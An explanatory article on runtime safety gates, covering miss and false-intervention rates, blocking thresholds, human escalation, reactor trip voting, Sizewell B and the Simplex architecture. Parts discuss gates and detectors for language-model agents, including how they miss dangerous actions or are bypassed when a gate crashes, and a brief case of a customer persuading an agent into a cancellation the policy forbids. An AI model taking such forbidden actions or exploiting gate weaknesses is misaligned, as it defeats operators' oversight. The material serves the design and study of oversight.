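# Runtime safety gates for autonomous systems: deciding whether to halt or proceed, what happens by default, and how reliable the decision is

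## What a safety gate decides and how its errors are counted

A runtime safety gate checks an autonomous system's next action or current course, and allows it, blocks it or replaces it with something safer before harm can occur. It is called "runtime" because it works for as long as the system runs, unlike testing, which happens before the system goes into use. Many road intersections have such a gate. A controller chooses which lights turn green, and a separate monitor checks the controller's signals. If the monitor detects a conflict, such as green in all directions, it switches the whole intersection to flashing lights. There are also gates in nuclear reactors, fighter aircraft, cars, robots and software agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out).

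Engineers add a gate when they cannot show that the system itself will always act safely. The gate can be much simpler than the system because it only has to detect danger, not do the job. But the gate can also halt a safe action or allow a dangerous one, and it can break down.

### One action through a gate

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) built gates small enough to follow step by step. They used a simulated airline service desk, where an agent talks to customers and changes bookings by calling software tools. A cancellation tool may check that the reservation exists and then cancel it, even if the airline's policy forbids the cancellation. The model is instructed to follow a document containing the policy, but when it fails to do so, there is often no warning. With gpt-4o-mini, a small model, 78% of the observed failures left the database wrong without any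 tool raising an error.

Suppose a customer persuades the agent to cancel a ticket that the policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent issues a proposal containing the name of the cancellation tool and the reservation details. Before the tool runs, the gate receives only this proposal and the current state of the database, not the customer's story. It looks up the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip, and compares them with the rule. It then either lets the tool run or blocks it and returns a reason in place of a result. The agent can use the reason to plan again. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same proposal and database state always produce the same decision.

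*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) defines a gate more generally. The gate takes in the actions already carried out, the proposed action, and any scores from judges, which are components that estimate whether the action breaks a rule. It then returns one of three decisions: allow, block, or substitute another action. Coding agents commonly have a further option, in which a risky action waits until a person approves or rejects it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes this as the standard pattern.

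The evidence available to a gate limits how good its decision can be. A gate can check a database to find out whether a passenger has already flown, but it has no comparable way to establish whether a click on a screen serves what the user asked for. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer's screen, therefore uses a language model as the gate. The model receives the user's original instruction, the state of the screen and the candidate action, and classifies the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. When the gate blocks an action, it returns a short explanation and the agent proposes another action from the same screen. If no proposal passes within a fixed limit, the episode ends and counts as a failure.

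The fallback is what the system does after the gate refuses an action. For a software agent, it can be as mild as leaving a task undone, though even that can mean the task fails. In one of the airline cases, the agent kept running into the same rejection without finding a permitted plan, and all five trials failed. A moving vehicle keeps moving while the gate refuses commands, so its fallback has to be an action, such as a controlled stop or a recovery manoeuvre.

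### What happens when something breaks

A fail-safe system ends up in a harmless state when it fails, usually stopped or switched off. Train brakes are the usual example. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so if a brake line splits or a carriage comes loose, the pressure drops and the brakes apply without anyone detecting the fault. This works because a stationary train is normally safer than a moving one with a broken brake line.

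An airliner's electronic flight controls cannot safely shut down in flight, so they have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a failure. Designers typically have several computers perform the same calculation and compare the results, so that one faulty computer does not disable the controls. Reactor protection systems also let several channels vote.

Fail-closed and fail-open describe only what happens to actions that need the gate's permission when the gate is broken, absent or unsure. A fail-closed gate refuses them and a fail-open gate lets them through. In a power cut, for example, a fail-closed motorised driveway gate stays shut until someone fetches a hand crank from a locked store, while anyone can push a fail-open one aside. Which is better depends on whether the owner worries more about keeping burglars out or letting the fire brigade in. "Fail-closed" is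 therefore not a synonym for "fail-safe", and for a fire exit the fail-safe choice is to fail open.

Software gates differ in whether they allow or block an action when something goes wrong. The airline gates of Reddy and colleagues fail open. If a gate's code crashes, the surrounding program records the error and allows the call, because the designers did not want bugs in the gates to create new false blocks. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots that take commands from a language model, fails closed. It rejects a command if the mission has expired, a field is missing, information about the robot's state is out of date, or the policy checker crashes.

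Refusing every action can leave a robot unsafe, because it may need to act to become safe. *AuthGuard-R* therefore keeps a small set of emergency actions under a separate policy, including stopping, releasing dangerous force and asking a person for help. It also warns against a controller that carries out the model's raw command when the gate's process has crashed. The system is then fail-open even though every rule inside the gate is fail-closed. Putting the gate on the only path to the motors prevents this.

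### Two errors, two rates

A gate makes a miss, or false negative, when it lets a dangerous action through. The miss rate, β, is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. A gate makes a false intervention, or false positive, when it blocks, brakes or takes over although the action was safe. The false-intervention rate, α, is the share of safe actions that it interferes with. Ray uses the same two definitions for a judge's errors.

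Precision is the share of interventions that were justified. People easily confuse it with the two error rates because it is often the simplest of the three to measure. Reddy and colleagues audited their gates by checking each rejected call against the benchmark's reference solution, and counted a block as false if the reference solution made the same call. The cancellation gate rejected 161 calls, all correctly. A gate for baggage allowances rejected 42, but 40 of those were legitimate, so its precision was 5%. A gate with fixed rules and exact data can therefore still err if the programmer encodes a rule wrongly. Both error rates remain unknown because the audit covered only rejected calls. Calculating α also requires a count of the safe calls that passed, and the other rate requires a count of the dangerous ones that passed.

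Gates that rely on a language model's judgement fail in more varied ways. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a model that checks each step an agent proposes, and analyses all 575 of the model's wrong judgements on a set of fixed benchmarks. Of these, 307 were false positives. In 44% of the false positives the agent was using a sensitive tool harmlessly, in 26% the agent had safely handled something suspicious, and in 21% the model had classified clumsy work as dangerous. The 268 misses were more varied. Violations of authorisation or privacy made up 17.5% of them, and another 17.5% were risks spread over several steps, which are hard to detect from a single action.

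Both rates also depend on someone first labelling the actions safe or dangerous. Turan had a language model label 125 coding-agent actions three times, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Overall agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Simulated reviewers are a weak stand-in for people, and Turan chose many of the actions because they were hard to classify. Still, the same gate's measured miss rate can change a good deal depending on who labels the actions.

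### When danger is rare, most interventions are false

Take 100,000 proposed actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and a gate with a miss rate of 10% and a false-intervention rate of 1%.

| | Dangerous actions | Safe actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate blocks | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Gate allows | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The gate is right about 99% of the actions, and yet only 90 of its 1,089 blocks, or 8.3%, stop anything dangerous. The reason is just that 1% of 99,900 is a much larger number than 90% of 100. If q is the share of actions that are dangerous, the general formula is

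precision = q(1 − β) / [q(1 − β) + (1 − q)α].

Halving the miss rate from 10% to 5% raises precision, the share of blocks that are correct, only from 8.3% to 8.7%. To make half the blocks correct, the designer would have to cut the false-intervention rate from 1% to about 0.09%.

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. In the paper's example, a small site produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intruders. If a detector caught all 20 but also raised a false alarm on one in 1,000 harmless records, about 2% of its alarms would be real. For two thirds to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be one in 100,000. Axelsson expected that a security officer faced with mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms.

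The same arithmetic applies to detectors for software agents, but it is often hard to see in published test results because so many of the test cases are dangerous. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on a test set in which 87% of runs had failed. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the expected precision of its combined detector falls to 0.25 if 5% of runs fail and to 0.06 if 1% do.

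Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, looked at eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or abnormally behaving agents. The share of attacks or anomalies in the mixed test sets ranged from 16% to 86%, and no evaluation varied it. They then tested their own detectors at lower shares. One of them ranks a random attacked session above a random harmless one 88% of the time, but when 2% of sessions contain an attack, it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When 0.1% do, 0.4% of its alerts are correct. These detectors examine finished sessions, so they cannot stop an attack. A gate with the same error rates would produce the same ratio of false alerts to true ones, and its false alerts would interrupt somebody's work instead of adding to an analyst's queue.

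Their results also show that a single false-intervention rate can mislead. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions that were harder to tell from attacks. With 2% of sessions attacked, precision was 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard. So a developer who reports α needs to specify which safe actions it was measured on.

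### Where to set the threshold

A gate with 11 false blocks for every correct one may still be worth having, depending on how much harm each kind of error does. Elkan (2001) derived the rule for such decisions in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Let p be the probability that the action is dangerous, given the evidence available to the gate. Let F be the loss from a false block and M the loss from a miss, and assume that correct decisions incur no loss.

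- Blocking costs F if the action was safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F.
- Allowing costs M if the action was dangerous, so its expected cost is pM.

Blocking is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)F < pM. Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), and therefore the rule is to block when

p > F / (F + M).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and the gate should block an action that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

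Only the ratio of F to M matters, but when correct decisions also have costs, F must be the extra cost of blocking a safe action rather than allowing it, and M the extra cost of allowing a dangerous action rather than blocking it. Elkan points out that people get this wrong by measuring the costs of different outcomes from different baselines. Elkan's example is a well-known loan dataset in which refusing a loan costs 1 if the applicant would have repaid and 0 if not, although the bank has the same amount of cash after either refusal.

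Suppose a false block counts as 1 unit of loss and a miss as 1,000. Over the 100,000 actions above, the total loss is 100,000 with no gate and 99,900 if everything is blocked. With the gate it is 10 × 1,000 + 999 = 10,999, almost nine tenths less than with no gate, even though eleven in twelve of the gate's blocks are mistakes. If a miss counts as only 10, the total is 1,000 without the gate and 1,099 with it, so the operator would do better to remove it. The gate is better than no gate only when a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false block. Once a miss is more than about 9,900 times as bad, blocking everything, which amounts to not running the system at all, produces less loss than using this gate.

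Turan found something close to that limit with real scores. When the worst kind of miss counted as much as 50 false alarms, the policy with the lowest total weighted error for the 125 coding-agent actions sent almost all of them to a person. This result depends heavily on the sample, since two thirds of the actions were labelled as needing approval or a block. Where nearly all actions are routine, the same scores and weights could well favour a policy that sends fewer of them to a person.

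The rule for sending an action to a person is slightly different, because asking takes the same amount of the person's time whether or not the action turns out to be dangerous. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the rule for a model that must either act on its own prediction or ask. The model should ask when its probability of being wrong exceeds the loss from asking divided by the loss from an error. If the loss from an error is four times the loss from asking, the model should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure.

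That derivation treats the person's answer as correct, which becomes doubtful as the number of questions grows. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then gets worse with each further one. When the gate escalated all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it escalated 64% of the actions. The fatigue curve is assumed and nobody has fitted it to real reviewers, so the percentages mean little in themselves. It is plausible, though, that a needless question leaves the reviewer with less attention for a later, more important one.

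All of these rules need p to be calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the actions given a probability of 2% should be dangerous. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred eight language models' confidence in their own accuracy on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals, and found the models overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. A constant bias in the probability shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. A small bias does little harm at a threshold of 75%, but at a threshold of 0.1%, underestimating danger by 0.1 percentage points doubles the effective threshold, and overestimating it by the same amount makes the gate block every action.

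A classifier can also be miscalibrated because danger is rarer in use than in its training data. Developers often train on data in which about half the examples are dangerous, so the classifier's probabilities are correct for a setting where half of all actions are dangerous. Elkan gives the correction for a different base rate, assuming that dangerous and safe examples each look the same as they did in training. A score of 90% from such a classifier means odds of 9 to 1. Where one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the correction divides those odds by 999, which gives a probability of about 0.9%. The gate should still block that action if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, but not if a miss is 50 times as bad, because the threshold for blocking is then about 2%.

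The threshold rule also treats each decision as final. Ray adds a term equal to the expected later cost after a block minus the expected later cost after allowing the action. When the two costs are equal, the term is zero, which leaves Elkan's rule. They differ if, for example, an agent responds to a block by trying another dangerous route to the same goal, which makes blocking less valuable than Elkan's rule implies.

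### How misses add up

An error rate per action can look small and still be unacceptable over a long run. Suppose that each action is dangerous with probability q and that the gate misses a dangerous action with probability β. The probability that a given action is both dangerous and missed is qβ, so the probability that it does not lead to a miss is 1 − qβ. If the actions are independent of one another, an assumption that an agent's reactions to being blocked can easily break, the probability of getting through H actions without a miss is (1 − qβ)^H. The probability of at least one miss is therefore

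1 − (1 − qβ)^H.

With the figures used earlier, q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a missed danger. The probability of at least one miss is about 10% over 1,000 actions, about 63% over 10,000, and above 99% over 50,000.

To bring the figure for 10,000 actions down to 1%, the designer would need to cut the miss rate from 10% to about 0.1%. Lowering the threshold on the same scores would reduce misses but increase false interventions, and this gate already makes about 100 of those in 10,000 actions. The designer could instead give the gate better evidence or make the system propose fewer dangerous actions, since q and β enter the formula in the same way.

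Anyone who wants to deploy such a system has to persuade others that its error rates are low enough. In many industries, they do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a system with a gate, the argument has to cover how often the gate wrongly blocks or wrongly allows an action under the conditions of that use, and whether the fallback is safe when the gate blocks an action or breaks down.

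## Nuclear reactor trip systems: voting channels and proof of rare failure

A reactor trip system is a safety gate whose only action is to shut the reactor down. It monitors the plant and acts only when a measurement, such as the coolant temperature or the density of neutrons in the core, crosses a set limit. Engineers call each occasion when the reactor needs to be shut down a "demand", and they call the fraction of demands the system misses its "probability of failure on demand". The individual checks are mostly simple but numerous. Welbourne, in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, estimates that the checks for a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, take about 80 logic diagrams to describe.

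The trip system shuts down the chain reaction by dropping neutron-absorbing control rods into the core. In a pressurised water reactor, electromagnetic grips hold the rods above the core. The trip system cuts the current, and the rods fall under their own weight within a few seconds. A power cut also releases them, so this part of the design is fail-safe in the same way as train brakes.

The reactor still produces heat after the rods stop the chain reaction. The products of earlier fission keep decaying, and immediately after shutdown they give off 6 or 7% of the reactor's full power, which in a large reactor is about 200 megawatts. The plant must remove this decay heat for days, and electric pumps, unlike the rods, need power to work. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the three running reactors shut down correctly when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling,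 and their cores melted. A false trip therefore loses electricity and also creates a need for cooling that would not otherwise have arisen.

### Voting between channels

Trip systems usually have three or four channels, each with its own sensors and electronics, and trip the reactor when enough of them vote for it. In "2-out-of-3" voting, two votes from three channels are enough. Suppose that each channel errs independently, missing 1% of demands and voting to trip on 1% of the occasions when there is no demand. Real channels do much better, but these figures keep the arithmetic easy.

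With 1-out-of-2 voting, the system misses a demand only if both channels miss it, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But either channel can cause a false trip, so the false-trip rate is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. With 2-out-of-2 voting, the two figures change places. A 2-out-of-3 system errs when at least two channels err together, and if each errs with probability p, the probability of that is

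3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.01 this is about 0.03%, for misses and false trips alike.

| Arrangement | Demands missed | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| 1-out-of-2 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 2-out-of-2 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| 2-out-of-3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 2-out-of-4 | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

A second channel reduces one type of error only by increasing the other, while a third makes it possible to reduce both by a factor of more than 30. A fourth also lets technicians take one channel out of service for testing and leave a 2-out-of-3 system running.

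### Causes that the channels share

All of these figures depend on the channels failing independently. Suppose instead that on 0.1% of demands something disables every channel at once, and that each channel still misses 1% of demands overall. If C is the probability of the shared cause and D the probability that the vote fails for other reasons when the shared cause is absent, the system's miss rate is

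C + (1 − C)D.

The 2-out-of-3 system now misses 0.124% of demands, about four times as many as before, and the 2-out-of-4 system misses 0.1003%. Adding channels reduces D but does not change C. A system in which any one of four channels could trip the reactor would miss one demand in 100 million if the channels failed independently, but with the shared cause it misses slightly more than one in 1,000.

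Fires, earthquakes, manufacturing defects and mistakes in the requirements can all affect several channels together. Welbourne puts the lowest justifiable failure rate for redundant channels of one design at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 demands. Software is especially prone to shared failures because it does not wear out but fails when an input triggers a design fault, so identical copies given the same input will fail together. Running the same program on four channels therefore protects against a broken processor but provides very little protection against a bug.

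The obvious remedy is to have separate teams write different programs. Knight and Leveson tested this by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, as Butler and Finelli (1993) recount in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The usual explanation, given by Littlewood and Rushby (2011) in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, is that some demands are intrinsically harder than others, so different versions tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose a tenth of demands are hard, and each of two versions misses 10% of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each version then misses 1% of all demands. Even if the versions fail independently on the hard demands, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of all demands, which is ten times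 the 0.01% expected if they failed independently across all demands. Using different programs still helps a good deal in this example, but it is difficult for an assessor to find out how much it helps in a particular plant.

### Sizewell B

British engineers and regulators had to deal with this problem at Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the Suffolk coast that has generated electricity since February 1995 (Office for Nuclear Regulation, 2025). Its main trip system runs on software. Welbourne roughly calculates how reliable such protection must be. Regulators typically want all radioactive releases combined to occur less than once in a million years. Some faults that need a trip, such as a loss of the water supply to the boilers, can happen up to ten times a year, so protection against them must fail no more than once in 10 million demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation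 of ultra-high dependability…*, give the same figure for the protection needed at Sizewell B.

No single system could support that claim, so the reactor has two. The primary protection system is software-based, and the secondary is hard-wired, with no software. Either can trip the reactor, and each has four channels with 2-out-of-4 voting. According to Hansard (1989), the record of the UK Parliament, the designers meant the primary system to protect against all faults and the secondary one only against the "less unlikely" ones. Relying on the primary system alone is reasonable for faults that are rare enough. If a fault is expected once in 10,000 years and the primary system fails on one demand in 1,000, an unprotected event is expected once in 10 million years.

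The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it does much more than trip the reactor, such as testing its own hardware and managing its spare channels. Littlewood, who took part in the assessment, and Rushby write that nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults. The primary system was instead required to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 1 in 1,000. For the frequent faults, the secondary system therefore had to provide the remaining factor of 10,000. Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities is valid only if they fail independently.

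Even the modest claim required a great deal of evidence. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the regulator, refused to let the software operate until the owner, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the inspectors wanted excellence of production, an independent assessment of the design and comprehensive testing. *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992), written by two of the inspectors, describes a "special case procedure" they developed because software did not fit the usual method for assessing protection systems.

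Reviewers read the documents and the code, analysed the program with software tools and traced each requirement to the part of the program that met it. They also checked that the machine code in the computers matched the source code they had read, since a compiler fault could have made the two differ. Engineers then fed randomly generated sequences of plant readings to the equipment to see whether it tripped when it should. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes the purpose-built rig that Rolls-Royce and Associates developed for these tests. Welbourne puts the total effort at 250 person-years, or roughly one for every 400 lines of code.

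The Independent reported an open letter to the inspectorate in which a professional society's task force on safety-critical software objected to a safety argument that depended on every item in a 100,000-line program. The task force also pointed to gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification, and it wanted Nuclear Electric to upgrade the hard-wired system.

A study group of the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations later reached a fairly similar view about future plants in *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (1997). Littlewood chaired the group, and its members included an engineer from Nuclear Electric. The group considered recent British experience very expensive for the "rather modest integrity" that the regulator had accepted. It also thought that some plants might need a very simple backup, possibly hard-wired, because only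 extreme simplicity makes it plausible to claim that a system has no design faults of certain kinds.

British practice still combines a review of how the manufacturer built the software with separate checks on the finished product. EDF Energy (2024), which now runs Sizewell B, calls these two "legs" of the justification and lists testing with randomly generated inputs as one method available for the separate checks.

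### How many successful tests are enough

If a trip system has a probability p of failing on any one demand, and the test demands are independent, the probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, the system has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row, and a higher p makes that chance smaller. A tester who has seen 3,000 passes and no failures can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that p is below 1 in 1,000.

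For the general rule, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. Supporting a claim of a p ten times smaller therefore takes about ten times as many tests.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by probability of failure on demand, using the same tenfold steps. The last column below applies the 3/p rule to the upper limit of each level.

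| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands without a failure, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

The standard also recommends stricter development practices at each higher level, and manufacturers often rely on those practices when they claim a level. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that users of the standard still did not agree on how reliable a system would be if its developers followed the practices for a given level.

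Some reactor projects have run, or planned, tests on this scale. At Darlington in Canada, which has two different computer-based shutdown systems, the regulator's extra requirements included about 10,000 successful trips in response to random inputs. Welbourne understood the claim for each system to be about 1 failure in 10,000 demands. By the 3/p rule, 10,000 passes support only 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. They support the actual claim at about 63% confidence, and the remaining confidence had to come from other evidence, including mathematical analysis of the code. For the UK EPR, a later reactor design, the companies proposed 5,000 tests on the real equipment, while the Office for Nuclear Regulation expected 50,000. By the same rule, 5,000 tests without failure would support about 1 in 1,700, and 50,000 would support about 1 in 17,000.

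The rule gives the right answer only if the test demands resemble real ones in kind and frequency, and if the testers can tell a correct response from a wrong one. Littlewood and Rushby consider such testing feasible down to a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000. Faster computers have since allowed testers to simulate far more demands, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that doubts about the simulator then matter more than the number of tests.

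One failure during the tests raises the number of demands needed from about 3,000 to about 4,700 if the system is left unchanged. But programmers will normally correct the fault, and the correction can introduce a new one. The Advisory Committee's study group concluded that the only safe course is often to treat the changed program as a new program, which means restarting the count from zero. These tests also don't measure the false-trip rate, which testers have to estimate from long periods in which the plant does not need a trip.

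### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers express the reliability of a flight control program per hour because it runs continuously, whereas a trip system acts only on demand. The usual target for functions whose failure could destroy an airliner is one failure in a billion hours. Supporting that target with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours of failure-free operation, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system or 34,000 years for ten copies running in parallel.

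Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, calculated how long testing would take for a slightly stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

Butler and Finelli then considered two ways around the problem. One is to test a program, remove each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, programmers had corrected a program until its failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001. Butler and Finelli extended that trend to the ten-hour target, assuming ten inputs a second, and calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to find.

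The other way is to let three different programs vote. Suppose each gives a wrong answer once in a million executions and runs once a second. If they fail independently, the formula for 2-out-of-3 voting gives a failure probability of about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without independence, the probability could be anywhere from zero to roughly 1 in 100. Testing cannot show whether the programs fail independently unless it runs long enough to reveal very rare joint failures. If two programs fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal a joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove independence for fairly unreliable programs but can never establish it for extremely reliable ones.

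Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached much the same conclusion in the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They examined testing, extrapolation from corrected bugs, redundancy and good engineering practice, and argued that even all of these together fall short of what some applications require, often by several orders of magnitude.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that some engineers responded to this argument by wanting to give up failure probabilities for design faults altogether and demand better development practices. Others took it as a defence of the existing rules for aircraft software, which certify a program by how its developers built and checked it, on the grounds that nobody could do better. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both groups. They wrote that a calculation that gives little reason for confidence in a system before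 it enters service is useful to whoever decides whether to use it. They also denied having set a fixed limit such as 1 in 10,000, because what an assessor can show depends on the system and the evidence. Meanwhile, the requirements had become stricter. The protection for the UK EPR had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times less often than the protection at Sizewell B.

### A backup that may be perfect

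Littlewood and Rushby found a way to justify multiplying two probabilities without assuming that two complex programs fail independently. Their argument concerns a system with two channels, either of which can trip the reactor. Channel A is complex and has probability pA of failing on a random demand. Channel B is so simple that it may have no faults, in which case it will never fail. Let pB be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand.

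- The system fails only if both channels fail, so if B is perfect, the system does not fail.
- If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails on every demand on which A fails.
- The probability of a system failure is then at most the probability that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
- B's imperfection is a fact about its whole design and not about one demand. If the assessor already knows pA, learning that B is imperfect does not change the probability that A will fail this time.
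- The probability of a system failure is therefore at most pA × pB.

The fourth step does not work with two complex channels, because if one fails, that suggests the demand is hard and the other is more likely to fail too. Here that correlation does not invalidate the argument, because the second step already assumes that B, if imperfect, fails whenever A does.

The two numbers can come from different kinds of evidence, which reduces the testing needed. If pA is 1 in 1,000 and pB is 1 in 100, the product is 1 in 100,000. Testers would need about 300,000 demands without a failure to support that figure for a single channel. With two channels, they can test A on about 3,000 demands without a failure, and try to justify the remaining factor of 100 through mathematical proof and close inspection of B's small design.

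In practice assessors do not know pA and pB, and their estimates of the two may be linked. If A fails in a test because its designers misunderstood the requirements, the assessors have reason to doubt B as well. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a separate probability C that some shared cause defeats both channels. The bound becomes approximately

C + pA × pB.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, in line with the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for shared causes. With pA and pB as before, the total is about 2 in 100,000. If the engineers reduced both pA and pB to 1 in 10,000, the product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly above 1 in 100,000, about 100 times the failure probability that Sizewell B needed for its frequent faults. So an assessor who uses this value of C cannot support the Sizewell B target, however good the two channels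 are. Littlewood and Rushby think values of C as low as 1 in 10 million could be plausible for a system whose channels share almost nothing, and admit that their method may be too cautious for the strictest requirements.

They also describe an alternative by Littlewood and Povyakalo that doesn't need C. An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that pB is, can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 100 million, because the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%. A regulator may not have much use for such a strong claim if it has a 15% chance of being wrong.

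The least certain number is pB. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for thoroughly analysed software, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience of estimating such a probability. A proof that a program meets its specification doesn't help if the specification is wrong. The argument also applies only to demands that B can respond to, so at Sizewell B it would exclude the rarer faults that only the primary system covers. A single genuine failure of B in its final tests rules out the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel instead of repairing it.

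Adding B also adds false trips, since either channel can shut the reactor down. Designers can reduce them by letting the more capable channel overrule the simpler one, but then the two channels no longer protect independently. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because their feed tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. Commands from the main fuel computers had not reached the pumps. A separate, simpler device could warn of low fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its warnings unless both main fuel computers were classed as failed, and they were not. Littlewood and Rushby suppose that the designers added this condition to avoid false warnings, because the main computers had better data. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended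 that the simpler device should always be able to trigger the warning.

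## The Simplex architecture: an untrusted controller with a trusted backup

A reactor trip system never has to run the reactor, but many other machines need a backup that can take over the controls because switching them off would be dangerous. The Simplex architecture pairs an untrusted controller, which normally operates the machine, with a simpler, trusted one that takes over while it can still keep the machine safe. It is a well-known form of runtime assurance, which keeps an unverified controller safe by monitoring it in operation and intervening when necessary.

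Lui Sha and colleagues developed the design in the 1990s so that factories and armed forces could replace control software without shutting equipment down. Important equipment often ran copies of one program on several computers that voted, which made updates awkward. If a new program runs on a minority of the computers, the others outvote it, and if it runs on a majority, a bug in it brings down the whole system. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) calls this the "upgrade paradox". Under Simplex, the new controller may issue different commands from the old one as long as the machine stays within safe limits. Sha and colleagues built a demonstration in which a computer balanced an inverted pendulum, and invited the audience to change the control program and insert bugs while it was running. They reported that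 the changes could make the balancing better but not worse.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explained the principle with the example of sorting a list. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but a slow one is simple enough. A small verified checker lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add or change any, then tests whether the result is in order. If the fast program is late or its result is wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead.

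Commands to a machine are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a particular steering command is right. Sha's solution checks only whether the backup could still take over safely after the machine carries out the command.

### One control period

A Simplex system has an advanced controller, which nobody has verified, a baseline controller, which engineers have verified, and a decision module that chooses between them. The decision module is the safety gate and the baseline controller is its fallback. A state of the machine, such as a particular position and speed, is "recoverable" if the baseline controller can keep the machine safe from then on. In each control period, which typically lasts a fraction of a second, the system works as follows:

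- The advanced controller proposes a command.
- The decision module predicts what state the machine will be in at the next check if it carries out the command.
- If that state is recoverable, the decision module passes the command on.
- If not, the baseline controller takes over.

If the machine starts in a recoverable state, every command that the decision module accepts leads to another recoverable state, so the baseline controller can still keep the machine safe whenever the module rejects a command. This is true however the advanced controller works, so it can be a neural network, a language model or a person, such as the pilot of an F-16 with automatic ground collision avoidance. In Sha's example, a patient presses a button for more morphine after surgery, and the infusion pump has to be safe no matter how often the patient presses it.

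Sha considers the Boeing 777 another example of this principle. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. When the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

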